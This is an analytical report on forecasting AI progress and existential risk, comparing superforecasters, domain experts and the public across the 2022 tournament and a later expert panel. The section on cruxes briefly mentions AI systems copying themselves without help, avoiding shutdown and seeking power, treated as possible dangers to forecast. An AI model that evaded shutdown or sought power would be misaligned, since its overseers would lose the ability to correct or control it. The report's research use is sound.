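Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether working in the field makes someone better at forecasting it, because people outside the field rarely answer the same questions and most of the outcomes won't be known for decades. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, partly addressed both problems. Specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about threats to humanity, and enough of them concerned the next few years for the institute to score the first answers in 2025.

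### The participants and their incentives

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change, and 15 on long-run risks in general. The other 89 were superforecasters. A later post by the institute swaps these two totals.

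The experts were volunteers. Analysts checked their publications and work history, but the institute did not claim that the experts represented their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

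The tournament had four stages. Participants first answered alone and then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that draws on the forecasts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

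Participants could win money for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, for predicting what other participants would say, and for arguments that changed other people's forecasts. A prize for persuasion could reward people who are convincing but wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for such tournaments, therefore proposed scoring each argument by how much it reduces its readers' squared error. If an argument moves a reader from 20% to 40% and the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36, so the argument scores 0.28. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the argument scores −0.12. The method needs a known outcome, so it can't be used to distinguish good arguments about human extinction from merely persuasive ones.

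The institute counts 172 questions, while other accounts give 59, probably because many questions covered several dates. The institute also surveyed a separate sample of educated members of the public, who took no part in the tournament's group discussions.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores in standard deviations, which measure a difference against the usual spread between forecasters.

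Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the median participant and one who is more accurate than 57% of participants. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public near the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is strong evidence against using an untrained public sample for such questions, but it doesn't show why the public did badly. Tournament participants had more relevant knowledge or forecasting practice, and they also had months to work on their answers and colleagues to argue with.

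Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, enough to move a person from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. An organiser with a budget for twenty raters would therefore have gained more by taking the median of all twenty than by choosing which of the two groups to recruit from.

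The institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no expertise. The first was to predict that next year's figure would equal the latest one, and the second was to extend the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of their forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat extending the trend.

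Both rules did well partly because many of the questions suited them. Some were about unlikely events, such as attacks, that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will score well on such questions until something unusual happens, and then fail on the questions that matter most to someone planning for a catastrophe. The result is still awkward for anyone who pays for expert forecasts. Few elicitation studies report how a simple rule would have scored, and without that comparison a good score may only mean that the questions were easy.

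### The AI questions

Both pools expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
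| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were still badly surprised. Treated as forecasts on yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' figures have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' figures 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

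The groups could differ this much on AI and still be equally accurate overall, because AI was only one of several subjects and the superforecasters made up the difference on the others. The four outcomes in the table are about a tenth of the resolved questions. Given the Brier scores above, the superforecasters would have needed to score only about 0.03 better, on average, on the other 34 questions to equalise overall accuracy.

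Some of that difference came from questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Both also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

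In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about green technology, which didn't. The AI specialists may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may simply expect a lot from the technology they work on, and in 2022 this happened to make the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate. The second explanation fits METR's trial with programmers, in which machine-learning experts expected too much of AI.

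The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because much the same advances in language models drove all of them. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would have been wrong on every row of the table. Similar groups have since forecast AI again in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is a better test because it has many more questions.

### Extinction by 2100

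The two pools disagreed much more about the end of the century. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert at 3%, about eight times higher. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

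Experts also gave higher estimates for most of the other risks. The groups' forecasts were most similar where there were past records to work from, such as for global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They diverged over events that have never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

When asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction from 0.38% to only 1%, a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption. Their low figure therefore didn't come from expecting AI to stall, and most of the disagreement must be about what happens after such systems arrive.

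Waiting until 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so an observer who initially trusted the two groups equally should then give the superforecasters about a 50.7% chance of having had the better estimate.

Some experienced forecasters outside the tournament gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% on a question much like the tournament's, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Metaculus users who choose to answer questions about catastrophe may be more worried than most.

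### Why discussion did not bring the pools together

After four months of discussion, with money on offer for good arguments, neither side had persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-run estimates.

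Neither observation is decisive. An unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And people often overestimate how many others agree with them, whether or not they are right.

The format may also have hindered the debate. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the debate was spread too thinly, because the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. The full report says the experts included well-published AI researchers, but McCluskey met only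 a small fraction of the participants.

Many superforecasters, he wrote, suspected that recent progress in AI was hype that would lead to disappointment, as it had before. Benchmark results have since shown that they were too sceptical about short-run progress. But this error may matter less for their estimate of extinction risk than it first seems, since that estimate stayed low even assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive.

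### The follow-up with 22 participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and AI risk as the only subject. It describes this project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven, all domain experts, were concerned that it would. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested these eleven. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is not evidence of opinion in general.

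The participants read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The question was slightly broader than in the tournament, since "existential catastrophe" also covered a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
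|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The group's modest fall was therefore not entirely due to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock.

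#### Looking for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Most would be answered by 2030. The institute gives two examples of how much a fairly good crux would change an estimate. In the first, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. In the second, a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate rises to 3.37% if it happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. In each case the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the starting estimate, as they should for anyone who reasons consistently.

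Both participants in these examples would change their forecasts but remain far apart. The sceptic would be at about 3% after the alarming event and the concerned participant at about 6% after the reassuring one, but these figures follow different events, both unlikely, so they don't show that the two would nearly agree. The best crux for bringing the groups closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

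Part of the difficulty was that the two groups wanted to know different things. The questions whose answers would most change the concerned participants' views were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI systems would try to gain power in harmful ways. Progress on ordinary capabilities and the economic effects of AI over the next few years, which take up much of the public debate, would not have changed either group's views much.

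One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because they would take it as a sign of important new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. If so, their response is reasonable, but it also means that raters from the same circle are not fully independent.

#### What each side believed

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group gave it 88%. They disagreed about how soon such systems would far exceed human abilities, how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

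The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments that depend on several theoretical steps, and wanted demonstrations before raising their estimates. Some also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many uncommon tasks would still need people.

The concerned participants thought the natural comparison was between species. The arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and these participants thought humans would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than them. They were also more willing to rely on theory. Each group was therefore using a different comparison class, and the Good Judgment Project's training doesn't cover how to choose between them.

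The sceptics and the concerned participants were closer over longer periods. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the sceptics gave a median date of 2450 and the concerned participants 2045. So the sceptics did not regard AI as harmless, and several said that even a 1% risk was far too high. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which the estimates for 2100 do not show on their own, though timing matters a great deal for a question about this century.

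### Scoring forecasts by other people's answers

No one could collect a prize for correctly forecasting human extinction, so the tournament rewarded careful answers about it through reciprocal scoring, in which raters predict what other raters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend dividing people with good forecasting records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize gets smaller as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. The organisers can score the answers as soon as everyone has submitted them.

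The method depends on an argument about incentives. Suppose that Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone, so an answer given without thought is as stable as one based on a serious model.

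The lazy outcomes disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the work, and if they expect everyone who does the work to reach the same number. They can then win only by doing the work themselves. The second condition is a strong one, since people who studied AI risk for months in the tournament didn't reach the same number.

Experiments give the method some support. Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to predict other people's forecasts, to predict real outcomes under an ordinary scoring rule, or to answer with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. In a second study, separate groups of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers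 consider sound in hindsight.

But the direct test of accuracy used questions with answers, where a forecaster could expect good colleagues to end up near the truth. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters were far off, giving AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold standard by 2025. A participant who privately thought it likely, and assumed that other good forecasters would too, would have been right about the event but scored badly at predicting their answers. Karger and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the problem, writing that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth".

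Private knowledge causes a similar difficulty. If a forecaster has read an important article that the other team will not see, the best way to win is to ignore it. Karger and colleagues (2021) reply that large teams are unlikely to miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This argument works for an obscure article but less well for a specialist's practical experience, which 50 generalists may have almost no chance of acquiring.

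These limits matter when organisers use reciprocal scores to decide whose forecasts to believe. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so raters near the middle of a pool tend to predict the pool's estimates best. The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's estimates, so scoring them this way would make their forecasts seem less credible even if they were right about the danger. Organisers can more safely use the score to check whether people understand opposing views, or to give them a financial incentive to take an unanswerable question seriously.

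### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute looked for signs that short-run skill carries over to distant questions by checking whether the accurate forecasters agreed with each other. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not lean consistently towards high or low risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

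If this analysis included most of the 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 or more would have been statistically significant, so a strong link is unlikely, though a weaker one could still exist. The 38 questions, many of them easy and several with a common cause, measure skill only roughly, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. The participants were also all fairly skilled, and the effect of skill is harder to detect in a group where skill varies little.

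Superforecasters did not have better records than the experts on these questions, so an organiser can't dismiss the experts' 3% on that ground. It would also be hasty to adopt the 3% because the experts did better on the AI benchmarks. Predicting a test score two years ahead requires knowing how fast models improve, whereas the disagreement about extinction is mostly about what very capable systems would do and how people would respond. The institute's correlations also used accuracy across all subjects, so they don't show whether the people who were most accurate on AI alone held different views on AI risk.

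More questions will resolve in 2030, and some could show more about which pool is more accurate than survival to 2100 would. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both pools thought that result was more likely.

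## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts set against outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, covers far more AI questions than the tournament did. It started in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. Each month experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer five or six new questions, some of which resolve within months. From the second year they answer some old questions again, which shows who has changed their mind.

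### Recruiting the three groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the paper on the first three surveys, reports that 339 experts completed at least one of them: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it listed highly cited academics, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, employees of well-funded AI companies and researchers at prominent think tanks. The full lists had about 4,000 names, and invitees could recommend others.

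About 28% of the experts who joined the panel had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of expert, though this made little difference to the main results. The correction works only if the experts of each kind who joined, such as company employees, think like those who didn't.

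The superforecasters were easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 invited took part. The public group has about 1,400 members, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier online studies. Weighting matches the group to the American population on age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party, but can't correct for its members' diligence.

The groups also spend different amounts of time on the surveys. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate than experts, their extra time may be part of the reason. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

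### Ranges instead of single numbers

Panellists usually forecast a quantity by giving three numbers, called quantiles. For example, when asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert answered 9%, 18% and 28%. These numbers represent a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%.

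The Brier score doesn't apply to such answers. A common alternative gives each number its own penalty, where q is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75:

penalty = q × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast, or (1 − q) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower.

If the share turns out to be 30%, a panellist who gave 9%, 18% and 28% has penalties of 5.25, 6 and 1.5, or 12.75 in total. A panellist who was certain of 18% and gave it three times has a penalty of 18. If the share turns out to be 18%, the first panellist's penalty is 4.75 and the second's is zero. A narrow range therefore helps only panellists who have good reason to be sure.

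Ranges also show whether a group's forecasts vary because its members disagree or because each of them is unsure. The institute combines everyone's ranges into one distribution and splits its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Among the experts, each person's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation across all such questions, and differences between people made up 51%. Among the public, people's own uncertainty made up only 37%, so their ranges were narrow compared with the differences between them. A median hides both kinds of variation. For example, the median expert thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 25% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

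### How far apart the groups are

Experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert expected AI's best score by the end of 2030 to be 75% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. For AI's share of work hours in 2030, the median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public.

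The superforecasters' forecasts were usually close to the experts', but the difference varied by question. The table gives median forecasts on two questions from the first three surveys and two from the fourth, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in November and December 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
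| AI-discovered drugs' share of revenue from newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with at most five staff each reach a $10 billion valuation | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares the groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly means more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no statistically significant difference in 9%. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%, with no significant difference in 69%.

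These percentages exaggerate how much closer the superforecasters are to the experts, because researchers can detect smaller differences with a group of 1,400 than with a group of 60. Group size matters less if we pick one person at random from each group and compare how much progress they expect. Ignoring ties, the expert would expect more progress about 58% of the time against a member of the public and 55% of the time against a superforecaster. It is therefore hard to guess someone's view of AI progress from their group alone.

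An expert's field is even less informative. The institute compared each pair of fields on each forecast and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. The results don't clearly show economists to be sceptical about AI or employees of AI companies to be enthusiastic, despite their reputations. Each field has only about 70 to 120 people, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

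The institute also tested whether the public's forecasts were lower because some people answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions. It compared members who had forecast accurately in its other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show that the public's forecasts were reasonable, because people can forecast well on other subjects and still know little about AI.

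### A question about other panellists' opinions

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The 23% figure has been widely repeated as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, but they were not asked for that chance.

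The institute chose this wording because it can count the panel's votes, whereas no official statistic will show which scenario has happened. The first version of the paper reported the averages as probabilities, and readers made two objections. One was that some descriptions of the result left out the words about the best match. Those words matter because panellists may choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest of the three, even if AI still can't cure cancer.

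The other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A poll analyst who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist might see a 10% chance of progress so fast that 95% of the panel would call it rapid, and expect 15% to call it rapid otherwise. This panellist should answer 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%, more than twice the 10% chance they give to clearly rapid progress.

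The two readings give the same number only if panellists expect the whole panel to agree in 2030, whichever scenario occurs. That is unlikely, given that AI researchers polled in October 2026 disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence already existed. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

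The correction also affects the comparison between groups. The public is usually more cautious than the experts, but its average answer for the rapid scenario was slightly higher than theirs, at 26%. Because the question was about how the panel would vote, that answer may reflect how enthusiastic the public thinks other panellists are as much as what it expects from AI.

### Five forecasts set against results

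The institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve, but it appears not to have published a comparison yet. The fullest public scoring is by Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel. In October 2026 he compared a handful of the panel's forecasts with outcomes. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had done better but had also underestimated it.

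The table gives the groups' medians where Todd or the institute's written summaries quote them.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | – | – | 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
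| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI-assisted share of work, end of 2025 (most forecasters said 4%) | – | – | – | 5.7% |

#### FrontierMath

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, where the best score was 19% at the time of the survey. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public gave a central forecast of 90% or more by the end of 2030. AI passed 90% more than four years before that date.

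Anyone scoring the forecasts in November 2025 would have reached a different conclusion. The best score had reached 29% in August and was still 29% when the institute published its paper, which noted that progress had been slightly slower than one optimistic expert had claimed. By the end of the year, the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. That article examines a different survey, in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. So forecasters could predict this benchmark well over a short period, but the same survey's forecast for Cybench, which tests hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

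#### LiveCodeBench Pro

The panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The organisers change the problems regularly, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever models score on later sets.

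A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this result comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each but three between them, so the new model added only two to the total. A question that counts the best score on any of several small sets also favours high results, because one lucky run is enough.

Todd gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro in general, 53% by the end of 2025. That would match eight correct answers out of 15, perhaps from a later test or another quarter's problems. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but their error is larger on Todd's.

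#### Time horizons

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

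In the institute's figures, the new Mythos result passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours but not the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. Those last two forecasts were probably too low, since more than seven months were left in the year, but Mythos alone did not prove them wrong. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than Todd's, which is that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of the year and that AI had already reached this in April.

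#### Revenue and work

The superforecasters' revenue forecast was also too low, by a smaller margin. OpenAI and Anthropic passed it about five months early.

Much of the panel's apparent underestimation of AI use at work may come from the baseline the survey gave them, which was 2% of work hours. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that AI use would double from the level they had been shown. The reported result of 5.7% is within the revised range for the earlier level.

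#### What the scoring says about the groups

Todd chose these questions, and they are a small part of what the panel has forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, the chance of all five results ending up above the medians would be 1 in 32. But the questions are not independent, because better language models both raise benchmark scores and bring in revenue. Todd says that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or national output by now. The panel has therefore erred so far mainly on what AI can do in tests and how much money its makers earn.

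His ranking of the groups is plausible but not well established. Experts made higher forecasts than the public in the early surveys, so fast progress would make them look more accurate even if they overrate AI, as in the tournament. The forecasts for self-driving cars may be a better test of experts against superforecasters, because the medians are far apart (20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters) and the outcome depends on regulation and business decisions as well as technology.

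Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points instead of doublings. On a steady exponential trend, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in a given time would rise from 10% to 20% in the same time, not to 12%.

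Three of his five forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. If those ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about half the results to fall inside them. His record is consistent with that, but five questions, some still open, are too few to be sure.

### Revised forecasts in spring 2026

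The eighth survey repeated a question from the first, so the institute could see how the same people's views had changed in about nine months. Panellists forecast where AI would rank in 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10. The table shows the average level expected by people who answered both times.

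| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, closing roughly half the gap between the two groups. In 2025 superforecasters most often predicted that AI would be a technology of the decade, but by 2026 they most often predicted a technology of the century. The public's forecasts barely changed on average. Across all participants, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one level.

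On one question in the same survey, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

A simple extrapolation gives an earlier date than any of the three forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes a panellist who thought METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, and describes that range as likely. Even at four times a year, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours around the start of 2027. In the earlier tournament, the median forecast was no more accurate than extending the trend, so the extrapolation is some reason to prefer the superforecasters' date to the other two, and to suspect that all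 three are too late.

Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

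Here the experts estimated the probability of a majority vote, so their answers are probabilities, unlike answers to the question about scenarios. The date is still easy to misread because it assumes the event happens. The experts gave the event an 80% chance of happening and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by then. They also gave it a 75% chance of happening before 2065 if it happens at all, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

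Superforecasters were the most positive about AI's effects, although in the first surveys they had expected slightly less progress than experts did. About 70% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. A rater can be sceptical about AI's capabilities without being worried about harm, and vice versa.

The ninth survey covered severe harms, including losses from cybercrime and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The same panellists are also forecasting short-term AI questions, so the institute will be able to check whether those with the best records give different estimates of catastrophe.

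### The record of company leaders

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted faster progress than the panel has. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence before the end of Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

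They also expected larger effects on jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

The leaders' record depends on how much lateness the scorer allows. According to Todd, anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher. It had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's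 that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Both verdicts can be right about the same predictions. The website marks a prediction wrong if it misses its deadline, even if it comes true a few months later, while Todd's rule allows up to three times as long. Neither used a systematic sample. The website features the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail, and Todd found his rule after seeing the results. Several predictions are also too vague to score. For example, "better than almost all humans at almost all things" has no agreed test, unlike the panel's questions, which have resolution criteria set in advance.

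Some experts on the panel justified their forecasts of slower progress by pointing to the leaders' mistakes. One called Amodei's prediction about code "a fantastic dud", and another cited Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. If the leaders' predictions usually come true a year or so late, as Todd believes, it makes sense to push their dates back by about that much rather than ignore them.

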